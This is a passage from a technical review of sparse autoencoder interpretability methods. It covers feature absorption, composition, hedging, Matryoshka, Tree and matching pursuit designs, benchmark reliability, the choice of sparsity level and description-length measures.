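In the head described above, many SAEs also split the position attribute, which has only two values, into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small subset of sentences with the same position, and the subsets had little overlap and no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. Latents from different training runs and datasets were more similar than expected by chance, so random overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

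A toy model shows that over-splitting can lower an SAE's loss. The data form two clusters, with random scatter around each centre. Two latents, one for each centre, would describe them ideally. But for any L1 penalty, and even with unlimited data, an SAE with enough randomly placed latents can reach a lower loss, presumably because the extra latents also reconstruct some of the scatter. Makelov and colleagues don't think over-splitting is necessarily a failure, since the two-valued attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the activations. But the language model's behaviour changes as expected when they edit position with a single vector, so in this case the best sparse description seems to differ from what the language model uses.

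The same head also shows an effect called occlusion, in which one concept overshadows another. The head uses both the answer's name and the repeated name, and removing either has about the same effect on the model's output. Yet with the best settings, the SAEs had a reasonably accurate latent (an F1 of at least 0.5) for 85% of the answer names but only 10% of the repeated names.

The vectors for the answer names are slightly longer. When the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. Reconstruction error depends on vector length, so if the model relies equally on two concepts, the one with the slightly longer vector can still take up most of the latents.

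### Can a combination be a unit in its own right?

On one view, composed latents are errors because an SAE should describe how the network computes. If the network stores "blue" and "square" separately and later layers use them separately, a "blue square" latent describes what occurs together in the data and hides the fact that the model would use the same "blue" for a blue triangle. The experiments with names and positions support this view, as does the ablation experiment on "short", where the model took the first letter from one small component of the absorbing latent.

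The opposing view is that some combinations mean more than their parts. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can have a separate latent for it, which hides its parts, or represent it with latents for "star" and "coffee". But those two latents would also fire on a text that mentions a star and coffee separately. If the network has to distinguish the company from such a text, it needs a feature that is present only for the combination, and a latent for that feature would not be a mistake.

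When one feature is the parent of another, as "animal" is of "dog", there is some doubt about which decoder direction is correct for the child's latent. Suppose the network represents "dog" as the "animal" direction plus a part specific to dogs. A "dog" latent whose decoder direction is the sum of the two then matches the direction the network uses for dogs. The remaining fault is in the "animal" latent, if it doesn't activate on dogs.

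SAE training can't settle the dispute. Imagine two networks whose activations at some layer are identical on every input. In the first network, one later neuron responds to blue and another to squares. In the second, a single later neuron responds only when both are present. An SAE trained on that layer would be the same for both networks, including any "blue square" latent. That latent would combine two things the first network uses separately, but it would match what the later neuron detects in the second. Telling the cases apart requires looking at the later layers or intervening on the activations.

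### Telling the parts from the whole

A simple calculation can show whether a combination has a direction of its own. Let m11 be the average activation when both features are present, m10 and m01 the averages when only the first or only the second is, and m00 the average when neither is. Then compute

v = m11 − m10 − m01 + m00

If the features add up, v is zero, because each feature's direction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the network adds another direction for the combination, v is that direction. The four averages should come from texts that are otherwise similar, since any other difference between the groups would also show up in v.

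A nonzero v is not enough to establish that the combination is a unit, because v could be a side effect that no later layer uses. Removing v from the activations tests whether it affects the model's behaviour. If the model then treats "Starbucks" as a star and some coffee, the combination is a unit at that layer. If v is zero but a later neuron responds only to the combination, the network still stores the parts separately at this layer and combines them later. So a composed latent could be an error in one layer and correct in a later one.

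Some evidence suggests that meanings don't always combine additively in latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies the whole set of latents that fire on a text. These sets behaved additively on synthetic inputs, but on natural text, controlled changes in meaning didn't produce matching changes in the set. The paper suggests that treating a natural text as a simple collection of features fails, and describes its evidence as preliminary. Absorption could produce the same result even in a network that adds its features perfectly, because a small change in meaning can switch on a specific latent and silence several general ones.

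The calculation needs all four cases, so it works for "blue" and "square" but not for "German" and "Einstein". The second pair has no m01 because no texts describe an Einstein who wasn't a German-born physicist. For such pairs, one has to remove a part directly from the activation and check which facts the model can still produce.

The work that introduced meta-SAEs includes a similar experiment on GPT-2. The SAE has a latent for Tokyo and one for Paris, and swapping them makes the model give Tokyo the country, language, continent and currency of Paris. Other edits changed individual meta-latents. One removed Tokyo's meta-latents for cities, Japan and names starting with T, and added one of the Paris meta-latents, for features of Romance languages. The model then favoured French and the euro for Tokyo, but still placed it in Japan and Asia.

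This shows that part of a latent's direction can have its own effect on the model, but it is weaker evidence that the meta-latents are the parts the model uses. The researchers had searched through all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents to find edits that worked, and they couldn't separate some attributes. The edit also removed the meta-latent for Japan, but the model still preferred Japan to France as the country, though the ratio fell from about 330:1 to less than 3:1. Another edit, using a meta-latent for words containing "us", made the model place Tokyo in France, which the researchers couldn't satisfactorily explain.

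## Which changes to the autoencoder reduce absorption and composition, and what do they cost?

A latent for "blue square" may be right in one layer and wrong in another, but a general latent that fails to fire on arbitrary cases is a poor detector in any layer. Some proposed remedies restrict an SAE's weights to make such exceptions harder to express. Others change the loss so that the exceptions raise it overall.

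### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ, so the simplest remedy is to use the same direction for both (tied weights).

A tied latent for the parent can still skip inputs that contain the child, but its encoder and decoder would have to share the direction d1 − δ·d2. It would then add −δ·d2 to the reconstruction whenever the parent occurs alone, for a squared error of δ². In the toy model, the parent occurs alone four times as often as it occurs with the child, so this error outweighs the reduction in the L1 penalty for all but very small values of δ.

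Trained toy SAEs behave as this predicts. A tied SAE learns the parent and the child exactly with four features in 50 dimensions, and also with ten features in nine dimensions, where any two directions overlap by about 10%, probably more than in a language model. An untied SAE trained on the same ten features shows absorption as usual.

In the second setting, however, the tied SAE no longer reconstructs the activations perfectly. An untied encoder can point slightly away from similar features, which reduces interference from them. Bricken and colleagues noticed such offsets in their SAEs and considered them useful for telling similar features apart. In Neel Nanda's replication of that work, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder was only 0.5. Tying prevents these offsets, and it makes SAEs much less sparse on real activations.

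Opponents of tying the encoder and decoder weights also argue that the latents of untied SAEs are already mostly interpretable, so tying reduces sparsity for little benefit. Defenders reply that sparsity gained through absorption isn't useful, and that a language model may well represent dense properties such as "noun". Looking at the weights alone can't resolve the disagreement, because an encoder can differ from its decoder either to filter out interference or to create an exception to when a latent fires. Most of the evidence for tying also comes from toy models.

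Tied weights don't rule out composed latents either. A latent for red triangles can use the sum of the "red" and "triangle" directions as both its encoder and decoder direction. With a bias of −1, the latent fires only when both features are present, and it reconstructs their combination exactly. A tied SAE with enough latents could represent every coloured shape this way, provided its directions can have a length greater than 1.

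### Penalising similar decoder directions

An absorbing latent's decoder has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's direction, even if the parent and child features are perpendicular. Two composed latents that share a colour have a similarity of 0.5. Till therefore proposed adding a term to the loss that penalises similar decoder directions.

Whether the penalty stops absorption from lowering the loss depends on its form. Suppose the penalty is μ times the cosine similarity between the parent's and child's decoder directions. Near δ = 0, each unit of δ raises the penalty by μ and lowers the sparsity term by λ·p11. The clean SAE is therefore stable if μ is larger than λ·p11, which is only 0.005 in the toy model with λ = 0.1. A penalty on the squared similarity works less well because its slope is zero at δ = 0, so a little absorption still lowers the loss, however large μ is.

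The penalty didn't help in the toy model with two shapes and two colours because the individual features and their combinations have the same geometry. The individual features point up, down, left and right, and the combinations point along the diagonals. Each set has four directions at right angles or opposite to each other, so no penalty based on similarity can favour one set over the other. With three shapes and three colours in perpendicular directions, only the combinations would overlap. The failure is therefore weak evidence against using the penalty in larger SAEs.

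A more serious problem is that the network's own features may have similar directions. If a language model represents "Einstein" with a direction close to those of other physicists, the penalty pushes the corresponding latents apart even if they were correct, because it penalizes similarity whether it comes from absorption or from the network.

### Nested groups of latents

The most thoroughly tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and define groups of increasing size: the first m1 latents, the first m2, and so on up to the whole SAE. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. If ĥ(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

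loss = ‖h − ĥ(m1)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(m2)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(mn)‖²

An L1 SAE also has a sparsity penalty for each group, while a TopK or batch TopK SAE has only a small extra loss that helps revive latents that have stopped firing.

The parent-and-child example shows how this changes the incentive. If the small group contains one latent and the large group contains both, the parent's latent is more useful in the small group because the parent occurs five times as often as the child. When both features are present, the small group reconstructs only (1 − δ)·d1, so its squared error is 1 + δ². The 1 is unavoidable because the small group has no latent for the child. The δ² is a new penalty on absorption, and it arises because the child's latent supplies the missing part of the parent's direction only in the large group.

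With the toy model's frequencies and λ = 0.1, the average costs are as follows.

| | Clean (δ = 0) | Fully absorbed (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, small group | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Squared error, large group | 0 | 0 |
| L1, small group | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| L1, large group | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Loss of an ordinary SAE | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Loss of a Matryoshka SAE | 0.105 | 0.145 |

Full absorption (δ = 1) lowers the ordinary loss but raises the Matryoshka loss. The part of the Matryoshka loss that depends on δ is p11(δ² − 2λδ), which is smallest at δ = λ. A small amount of absorption therefore remains, but here δ is 0.1 instead of 1.

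The calculation also shows that the method protects the parent only if a group boundary separates the two latents. If both are in the smallest group, every reconstruction includes both, and absorption again carries no penalty.

Small groups should also discourage composition, because when latents are scarce, separate latents for shapes and colours reconstruct inputs better than latents for combinations. Once "red" and "triangle" in the small group have reconstructed a red triangle, a "red triangle" latent outside that group can improve the reconstruction only slightly.

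### Results on language models

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest containing 2,048. They compared these SAEs with six other designs trained on the same data in the same order. The table shows the first-letter test results for the Matryoshka SAE and for the ordinary batch TopK SAE it builds on.

| SAE | L0 | Absorption | Latents per letter | Variance explained |
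|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 40 | 0.49 | 3 | 72% |
| Matryoshka | 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption by about nine tenths, while unexplained variance rose from 28% to 30% and training took about 50% longer. At the higher L0 values tested, feeding the reconstructions back into the language model worsened its predictions about as much as with the comparison design. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption in Matryoshka SAEs increased only slightly as the SAEs got wider.

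The benefit also appears outside spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for both names, but its latent for female names still fired on them. This example is hand-picked, but it shows the intended result, in which specific latents add to the general one instead of replacing it.

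Keeping the general latents active uses up much of the sparsity budget. *Tree SAE* compares several hierarchical designs on GPT-2 small, including a Matryoshka SAE with two groups and an L0 of 32. In that SAE, the first quarter of the latents supplied about 26 of the 32 active ones, leaving about 6 for the other three quarters.

The evidence on composition is more indirect. Bussmann and colleagues averaged each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent and got a considerably lower value for Matryoshka SAEs. They also trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions. For the largest SAEs compared, the meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the ordinary ones. These measures detect shared directions, which both absorption and composition create, so part of the improvement may come from the drop in absorption.

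The researchers also varied the design:

- Using three groups instead of five increased absorption. Ten groups reduced it slightly but damaged reconstruction and interpretability scores. This is what one would expect if only group boundaries prevent absorption.
- Drawing the group sizes at random during training, which places a boundary between any two latents some of the time, performed about the same or slightly worse.
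- Giving the small groups less weight improved the language model's predictions from the reconstructions but increased absorption.

On models trained only on chess or Othello, where the state of the board provides known features, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs, and slightly worse at high L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

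### Two benchmarks that add little

Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on two tests of how well latents separate concepts. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every nurse is female, and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the latents for gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether ablating the latents for one concept damages the classifier for that concept and leaves the others intact.

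Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives good reasons to disregard both TPP and SCR. When he scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of TPP was 23% of its mean with 50 ablated latents. With 500 ablated latents, both scores fell during training, so an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many latents were ablated.

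Chanin did not audit the absorption score, because it is meant to detect one specific failure rather than measure overall quality. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 therefore doesn't depend on the discredited tests. The comparisons between three, five and ten groups are less reliable. When he trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than noise, and four of those measured reconstruction.

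### Hedging as the price of small groups

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and composition come from a short-sighted training objective and are not fundamental limits of SAEs. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues object that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because each small group of latents is itself a narrow SAE and mixes features that have no latent of their own into the latents it has.

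A short calculation shows how a missing feature leaks into a latent. Suppose a single latent has to cover two perpendicular features. Let V1 and V2 be the variances of their strengths, and C their covariance, which is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The decoder's bias can reproduce the average activation, so the latent only has to account for deviations from it. If the latent's direction is cos θ·d1 + sin θ·d2, the remaining squared error is

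V1·sin²θ + V2·cos²θ − 2C·sin θ·cos θ

A pure latent for the first feature has θ = 0, where the slope of the error is −2C. Unless the covariance is zero, the error can be reduced by tilting the latent toward the second feature or away from it. The best angle satisfies

tan 2θ = 2C/(V1 − V2)

If the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, V1 is 0.1875, V2 is 0.0475 and C is 0.0375. The best angle is then 14 degrees, so the latent contains a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. This matches the ratio Chanin and colleagues found in a trained SAE with one latent.

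The formula also gives the right sign in their other experiments. The latent contained none of the second direction when the features were independent, a positive component of it when they were positively correlated, and a negative component when they were negatively correlated. Hedging can therefore occur with only a correlation between features, while absorption requires something close to a hierarchy.

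A stronger sparsity penalty helps in only one of these cases. If the second feature sometimes occurs alone, a latent that contains some of its direction also fires on those inputs, and a large enough L1 penalty discourages the SAE from learning such a latent. In a strict hierarchy, the child never occurs alone, so a parent latent that contains some of the child's direction doesn't fire on any extra inputs. A latent that contains a negative component of the other feature's direction doesn't either. With two latents instead of one, the SAE separated the correlated features perfectly.

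Hedging puts the same mixture into a latent's encoder and decoder, whereas absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged. Chanin and colleagues use this difference to measure hedging in language models. They add 64 latents to a trained SAE and continue training it, along with a copy that has no extra latents. They measure how much more the old decoder directions shift along the new latents than along random directions. A larger shift along the new latents suggests the old latents had contained some of what the new ones represent.

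On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still present at 65,536. In one case, a single added latent responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the attribute that introduces these and other kinds of links. The smallest group in the main Matryoshka SAEs had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is severe.

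### Balancing the two errors

Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the encoder of the parent's latent, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues give each group's loss a weight β so that the two errors can cancel. If the large group has weight 1, setting the small group's β to 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and setting it to 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE.

We can estimate both errors in the example with one parent and one child. First, suppose the parent's latent fires at strength 1 and writes d1 + ε·d2. The small group gains from the leak ε when the child is present, while both groups lose when the parent occurs alone. The total error is smallest at

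ε = β·p11/(β·(p10 + p11) + p10)

Second, repeating the earlier calculation for absorption with the weight β gives δ = λ(1 + β)/(2β), up to a maximum of 1. With λ = 0.1, the results are:

| Weight of the small group (β) | Leak from hedging (ε) | Absorption (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Very large | 0.20 | 0.05 |

(The leak stops at 0.20 instead of 0.25 because the calculation doesn't let the parent's latent fire more strongly when the child is present.)

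Reducing either error increases the other. In this example they nearly cancel at β = 1, but a weaker sparsity penalty would reduce absorption, so they would balance at a smaller β. They also cancel only in the encoder, so the parent's latent fires at the right strength, but the part of the child's direction that leaked into the decoder remains.

In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, Chanin and colleagues found that β = 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. They started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that this solution is almost stable but doesn't test whether training would find it from another starting point. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single β worked for all three. The best compromise, 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. This fits the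 formulas, because hedging increases with the child's frequency, while even a rare child can be fully absorbed in a strict hierarchy.

They also trained balanced SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with five groups of 128 to 32,768 latents and ten seeds per setting. Each group had a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75 gave better results than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on single-latent classification, feature splitting and TPP, and absorption stayed low. SCR scores were better at larger fractions, which puzzled the researchers because SCR and TPP are supposed to measure the same thing. Given what the later audit found about both metrics, this disagreement may not mean much. The classification and splitting results are stronger evidence for balancing.

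### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Researchers usually identify these pairs from firing patterns, treating one latent as another's child if it fires only when the other does. *Tree SAE* argues that this condition isn't enough to establish a hierarchy.

One counterexample is a latent that fires on 20% of tokens and has no recognisable meaning. Many specific latents fire only where it does, so it would count as the parent of them all. In another case, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" seemed to have three children. Two fired on special cases of time, but the third fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the supposed parent also fired weakly for no clear reason.

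The paper therefore adds a second condition, on the decoder. A linear probe trained to detect the tokens on which the child's latent fires gives the direction of the child's concept. The parent's and the child's decoder directions must both be similar to the probe's direction, and the pair's score is the lower of the two similarities. The political latent fails this test because the direction for "today" is not very similar to the direction for "Republican".

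This second condition can filter out unrelated pairs, but it also gives a hedged parent a higher score than a clean one. In the toy model, the child's concept has the direction d1 + d2, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a clean parent. If hedging adds a quarter of d2 to the parent's latent, the similarity rises to 0.86.

The Tree SAE assigns most latents a parent in an earlier layer of the tree and sets a latent's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. This gate makes complete absorption by an assigned child impossible, because the child can't fire without its parent. The parent could still fire very weakly, but the Tree SAE discourages this with a nested loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE, which requires it to reconstruct the input from the first layer alone, from the first two layers, and so on. Neither the gate nor the loss rules out absorption by a latent elsewhere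 in the tree.

The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. The Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE both had much less absorption and splitting than a TopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE had slightly less composition, measured by the similarity of decoder directions, while the Tree SAE reconstructed the activations better than the other two. The Tree SAE also had substantially more pairs that met both conditions for a hierarchy, but this is less surprising because it was designed to meet them.

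The main drawback is dead latents, which never fire. If a latent's parent rarely fires, the latent receives little training and may die. The training procedure therefore moves dead latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly. In one test, this cut the share of dead latents to nearly zero, compared with 8% in one layer without it. But that test also applied an extra loss against dead latents to every layer. The main SAEs used this loss only in the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. *Tree SAE* still lists dead latents as a limitation and suggests a softer gate.

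### Matching pursuit

A matching pursuit SAE, proposed in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), changes the encoder instead of the loss. Instead of computing all latents at once, it selects them one at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Subtract that latent's contribution.
4. Repeat until k steps are complete.

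A general latent is meant to account for the general part of an activation, so that later latents describe only what is specific. According to *Tree SAE*, the method recovered a hierarchy in a toy dataset that neither an ordinary SAE nor a Matryoshka SAE could fully reconstruct.

However, the selection rule favors absorbing latents, as the parent-and-child example shows. With an activation of d1 + d2, a clean latent for either feature has a dot product of 1. An absorbing latent that points along d1 + d2 has a dot product of 1.41, so the SAE selects it first, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, and the parent's latent stays inactive. More generally, an activation has its largest dot product with the unit vector in its own direction, so the SAE always selects a latent for the exact combination first.

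Matching pursuit has no separate encoder, so its weights are in effect tied. The exceptions come from competition between latents, not from a negative component in an encoder. Because latents also compete in a TopK SAE, tied weights may protect against absorption less well there than in the toy L1 SAE where researchers tested them.

The results on GPT-2 small agree with this analysis. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the four designs in *Tree SAE*, but clearly more absorption and splitting than TopK. Their decoder directions were also more similar to each other, and their latents were less interpretable.

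### Comparisons on artificial data with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compares latents with known features on a larger scale, using an artificial test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child occurs only with its parent and siblings never occur together. Some features are much more common than others, their strengths vary, and there are weak correlations across the whole set.

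They trained SAEs of five designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five seeds. Two of their measures correspond to the two tests of purity: how closely the decoder directions match the true features, and the F1 with which each latent detects the feature it matches best. Matryoshka SAEs were best on both, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both tests. Batch TopK and JumpReLU, a similar design in which each latent has its own threshold, were in between.

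Matching pursuit's reconstruction advantage came partly from exploiting accidental overlaps between features rather than from finding the features themselves. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, the other designs explained less of the variance, but matching pursuit explained more, even though its latents matched the true features less well.

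The data contain many strict hierarchies, in which the parent is always at least as common as the child, and this suits Matryoshka SAEs. But the designs ranked in the same order when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the depth of the hierarchies, the strength of the correlations and how often features occur. One exception was that ordinary L1 SAEs had the decoder directions closest to the true features when feature strengths varied widely.

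The best Matryoshka SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.97. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs are the bottleneck, since every feature in this test is a linear direction by construction. Part of the gap may come from the width they chose, because hedging is hard to avoid with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. They consider this the right test because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. The smaller groups in a Matryoshka SAE have even fewer latents, so the shortage exists at every level.

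## Would a different sparsity level or another measure of simplicity do better?

Every design compared so far requires choosing an L0. Researchers usually treat this as a trade-off between a simpler description, which a lower L0 gives, and a more accurate reconstruction, which a higher L0 gives. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present on an input. An SAE trained with a lower or higher L0 than this learns mixed latents.

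### When too few latents can fire

Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. One feature is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A batch TopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learns all five features perfectly. With an L0 of 1.8, training moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there. The latents for the four features each pick up some of the direction of the feature they correlate with, but none of one another's.

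If the correlation is negative, the latents pick up a negative amount of the fifth feature instead. Negative correlations are common in language, so *Sparse but Wrong* predicts nonsensical mixtures, such as a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

A worked example in the paper's appendix shows why mixing lowers the error. An SAE has two latents, but only one can fire on each input. The first of two features occurs alone on 40% of inputs, and both occur on another 40%, always at strength 1. A clean SAE has a squared error of 1 whenever both features occur, or 0.4 on average. If the first latent instead mixes the features in a 6:4 ratio, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when the first feature occurs alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 when both occur. The average error falls to 0.154.

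In this example the second feature never occurs without the first, so it is a child of the first, and absorption does even better than mixing. With one latent along d1 and another along d1 + d2, the SAE can reconstruct every input perfectly using a single active latent. An L0 that is too low can cause absorption as well as mixing. The earlier batch TopK experiment with absorption also had too low an L0, at 2, when 2.14 features were present on average.

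The paper also proves that, for any number of features, an SAE with tied weights and no bias terms does not have even a local minimum of the error at the clean solution when L0 is too low. Under those assumptions, a latent should tilt toward any feature that the SAE sometimes fails to reconstruct when the latent fires. The trained SAEs instead showed no mixing between uncorrelated features and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. The decoder bias, which leaves only deviations from the average to reconstruct, probably explains the difference.

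### Too low is worse than too high

A larger experiment has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. The SAE learns all 50 at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent is a mixture, and the latents for common features are the worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents are mixtures, but many are still correct.

Starting training with L0 too low also does lasting damage. When L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features. When it rose from 2 to 11, many latents remained wrong, even though the SAE trained at the correct L0 of 11 for the last 5,000 steps.

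With the correct L0, a clean SAE can reconstruct everything, so reconstruction error no longer pushes it toward mixtures. But it still has no advantage over an absorbed SAE. In the parent-and-child example, both reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the absorbed SAE uses fewer latents than the budget allows. If anything else remains to be reconstructed, the absorbed SAE can use its spare latents for it.

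### Why better reconstruction can mean worse latents

Researchers who introduce a new SAE design usually plot its reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at each L0. *Sparse but Wrong* tests this practice with an SAE whose weights are set by hand to the 50 true features. At an L0 of 5, this SAE has a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE, whose latents mix features, has an error of 2.73, so a researcher using the plot would reject the correct SAE.

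Five latents can't describe an input with 11 features, so neither SAE gives a good account of it. But for a language model, nobody knows how many features are present, so a researcher looking at such a plot can't tell which part of it lies below the correct L0.

Larger artificial datasets show the same problem. In their benchmark with 16,384 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations between features increased the variance SAEs explained but made their latents slightly less accurate detectors. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four designs on the same benchmark, where 34 features are present on average. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest decoder direction, then averaged the results.

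| Design | Variance explained, k = 20 | Similarity, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Similarity, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.83 |
| Batch TopK | 80% | 0.32 | 89% | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 | 89% | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 | 84% | 0.38 |

An SAE can explain 80% of the variance while its directions barely resemble the true features. All four designs did better with far too many active latents than with too few. But the similarity score, like Conjecture's, doesn't account for extra latents, so it would understate the harm from a high L0. The Matryoshka SAE came last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own comparison, which suggests that the ranking of designs depends heavily on training settings or on the measure.

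Choosing L0 well isn't enough either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison included the true L0 of 34, and even at that value no design had near-perfect detectors.

### Looking for the correct L0 without labels

Mixed latents tend to share directions, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions of all pairs of latents. If the features are perpendicular, two latents that each contain an amount γ of the same third feature have a similarity of γ², and clean latents have a similarity of zero.

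In the toy model with 50 features, this average is lowest at the true L0 of 11. It is also lowest near the true value when the features have to overlap because they share only 40 dimensions. For an SAE with only 25 latents, the minimum moves to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on an input on average. The correct L0 is therefore higher for wider SAEs.

The researchers then trained batch TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with L0 values from very low to very high. The curve for Llama had a clear minimum. The curve for layer 5 of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range but rose sharply once L0 became too low. In both models that rise began at an L0 of about 200, where probes that use a few latents also performed best on more than 100 classification tasks. Most open-source SAEs in the collection the researchers checked have an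 L0 below 100.

This is reasonable evidence that many published SAEs are too sparse for such tasks, but weaker evidence about single latents. In the experiments on layer 12 of Gemma, each probe could combine 16 latents, so it could use an absorbing latent to cover cases the general latent missed. In the first-letter test, single latents did best at an average L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer.

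The similarity measure is also poorly suited to detecting absorption. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs of latents, and a parent's latent and one absorbing child make up only one of those pairs. Like a penalty on similar decoder directions, the measure can also penalize an SAE for correctly giving related features similar directions.

There may be no single correct L0 for all latents. At an L0 of 750, inputs had smaller projections onto most decoder directions than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but some projections were unusually large. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, performed better at high L0. In the toy model, their L0 also stayed near the correct value over a wide range of sparsity penalties. An attempt to adjust L0 automatically during training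 worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

Another response is to replace L0 with a different measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations to someone else. The sender transmits which latents fire and how strongly, together with the decoder, and the receiver rebuilds the activations. The description length is the number of bits this takes:

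description length = bits for the latent activations + bits for the decoder

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the SAE with the shortest description among those that reconstruct the activations to within a chosen tolerance. This applies the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. They leave the decoder out of the description length because a sender would transmit it only once, while the description of the activations grows with the amount of data.

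If an SAE has D latents and each active one needs B bits for its strength, an upper bound on the cost per input is

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify one latent among D. An SAE for GPT-2 small with an L0 of 65, about 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength needs at most about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly would take 5,376 bits. (The comparison flatters the SAE somewhat, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.)

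At the opposite extreme, an SAE has one latent for every possible activation, so L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues assign a latent to every possible sequence of 128 tokens and calculate a cost of 13,993 bits. However, they multiply B by log₂ D instead of adding them, and the formula above gives about 2,006 bits. Even this is too high for a real dataset, because most of those sequences never occur. A billion activations need only a billion latents, and identifying one of them takes 30 bits.

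By that count, an SAE that memorises its data beats the ordinary one easily, because the method leaves out the bits needed to describe the decoder. Counting them rules out the memorising SAE. The table includes them, at 7 bits per number, spread over a billion tokens.

| Code | Bits per token for activations | Bits per token for the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 1,405 | 0.13 |
| One latent per activation in the data | 30 | 5,376 |

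The decoder term is negligible only if the number of latents stays fixed as the dataset grows, so it is safe to ignore when comparing SAEs of ordinary width, but not when explaining why extreme sparsity is bad.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained batch TopK SAEs of different widths and L0 values, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and rounded each active latent's strength to about 5 bits. They then computed the description length from how often each latent took each value.

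Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long descriptions because the descriptions had to include the strengths of many active latents. These latents were small fragments of digits. Wide SAEs with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because identifying the active latents took more bits, and their latents resembled whole digits from the dataset. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

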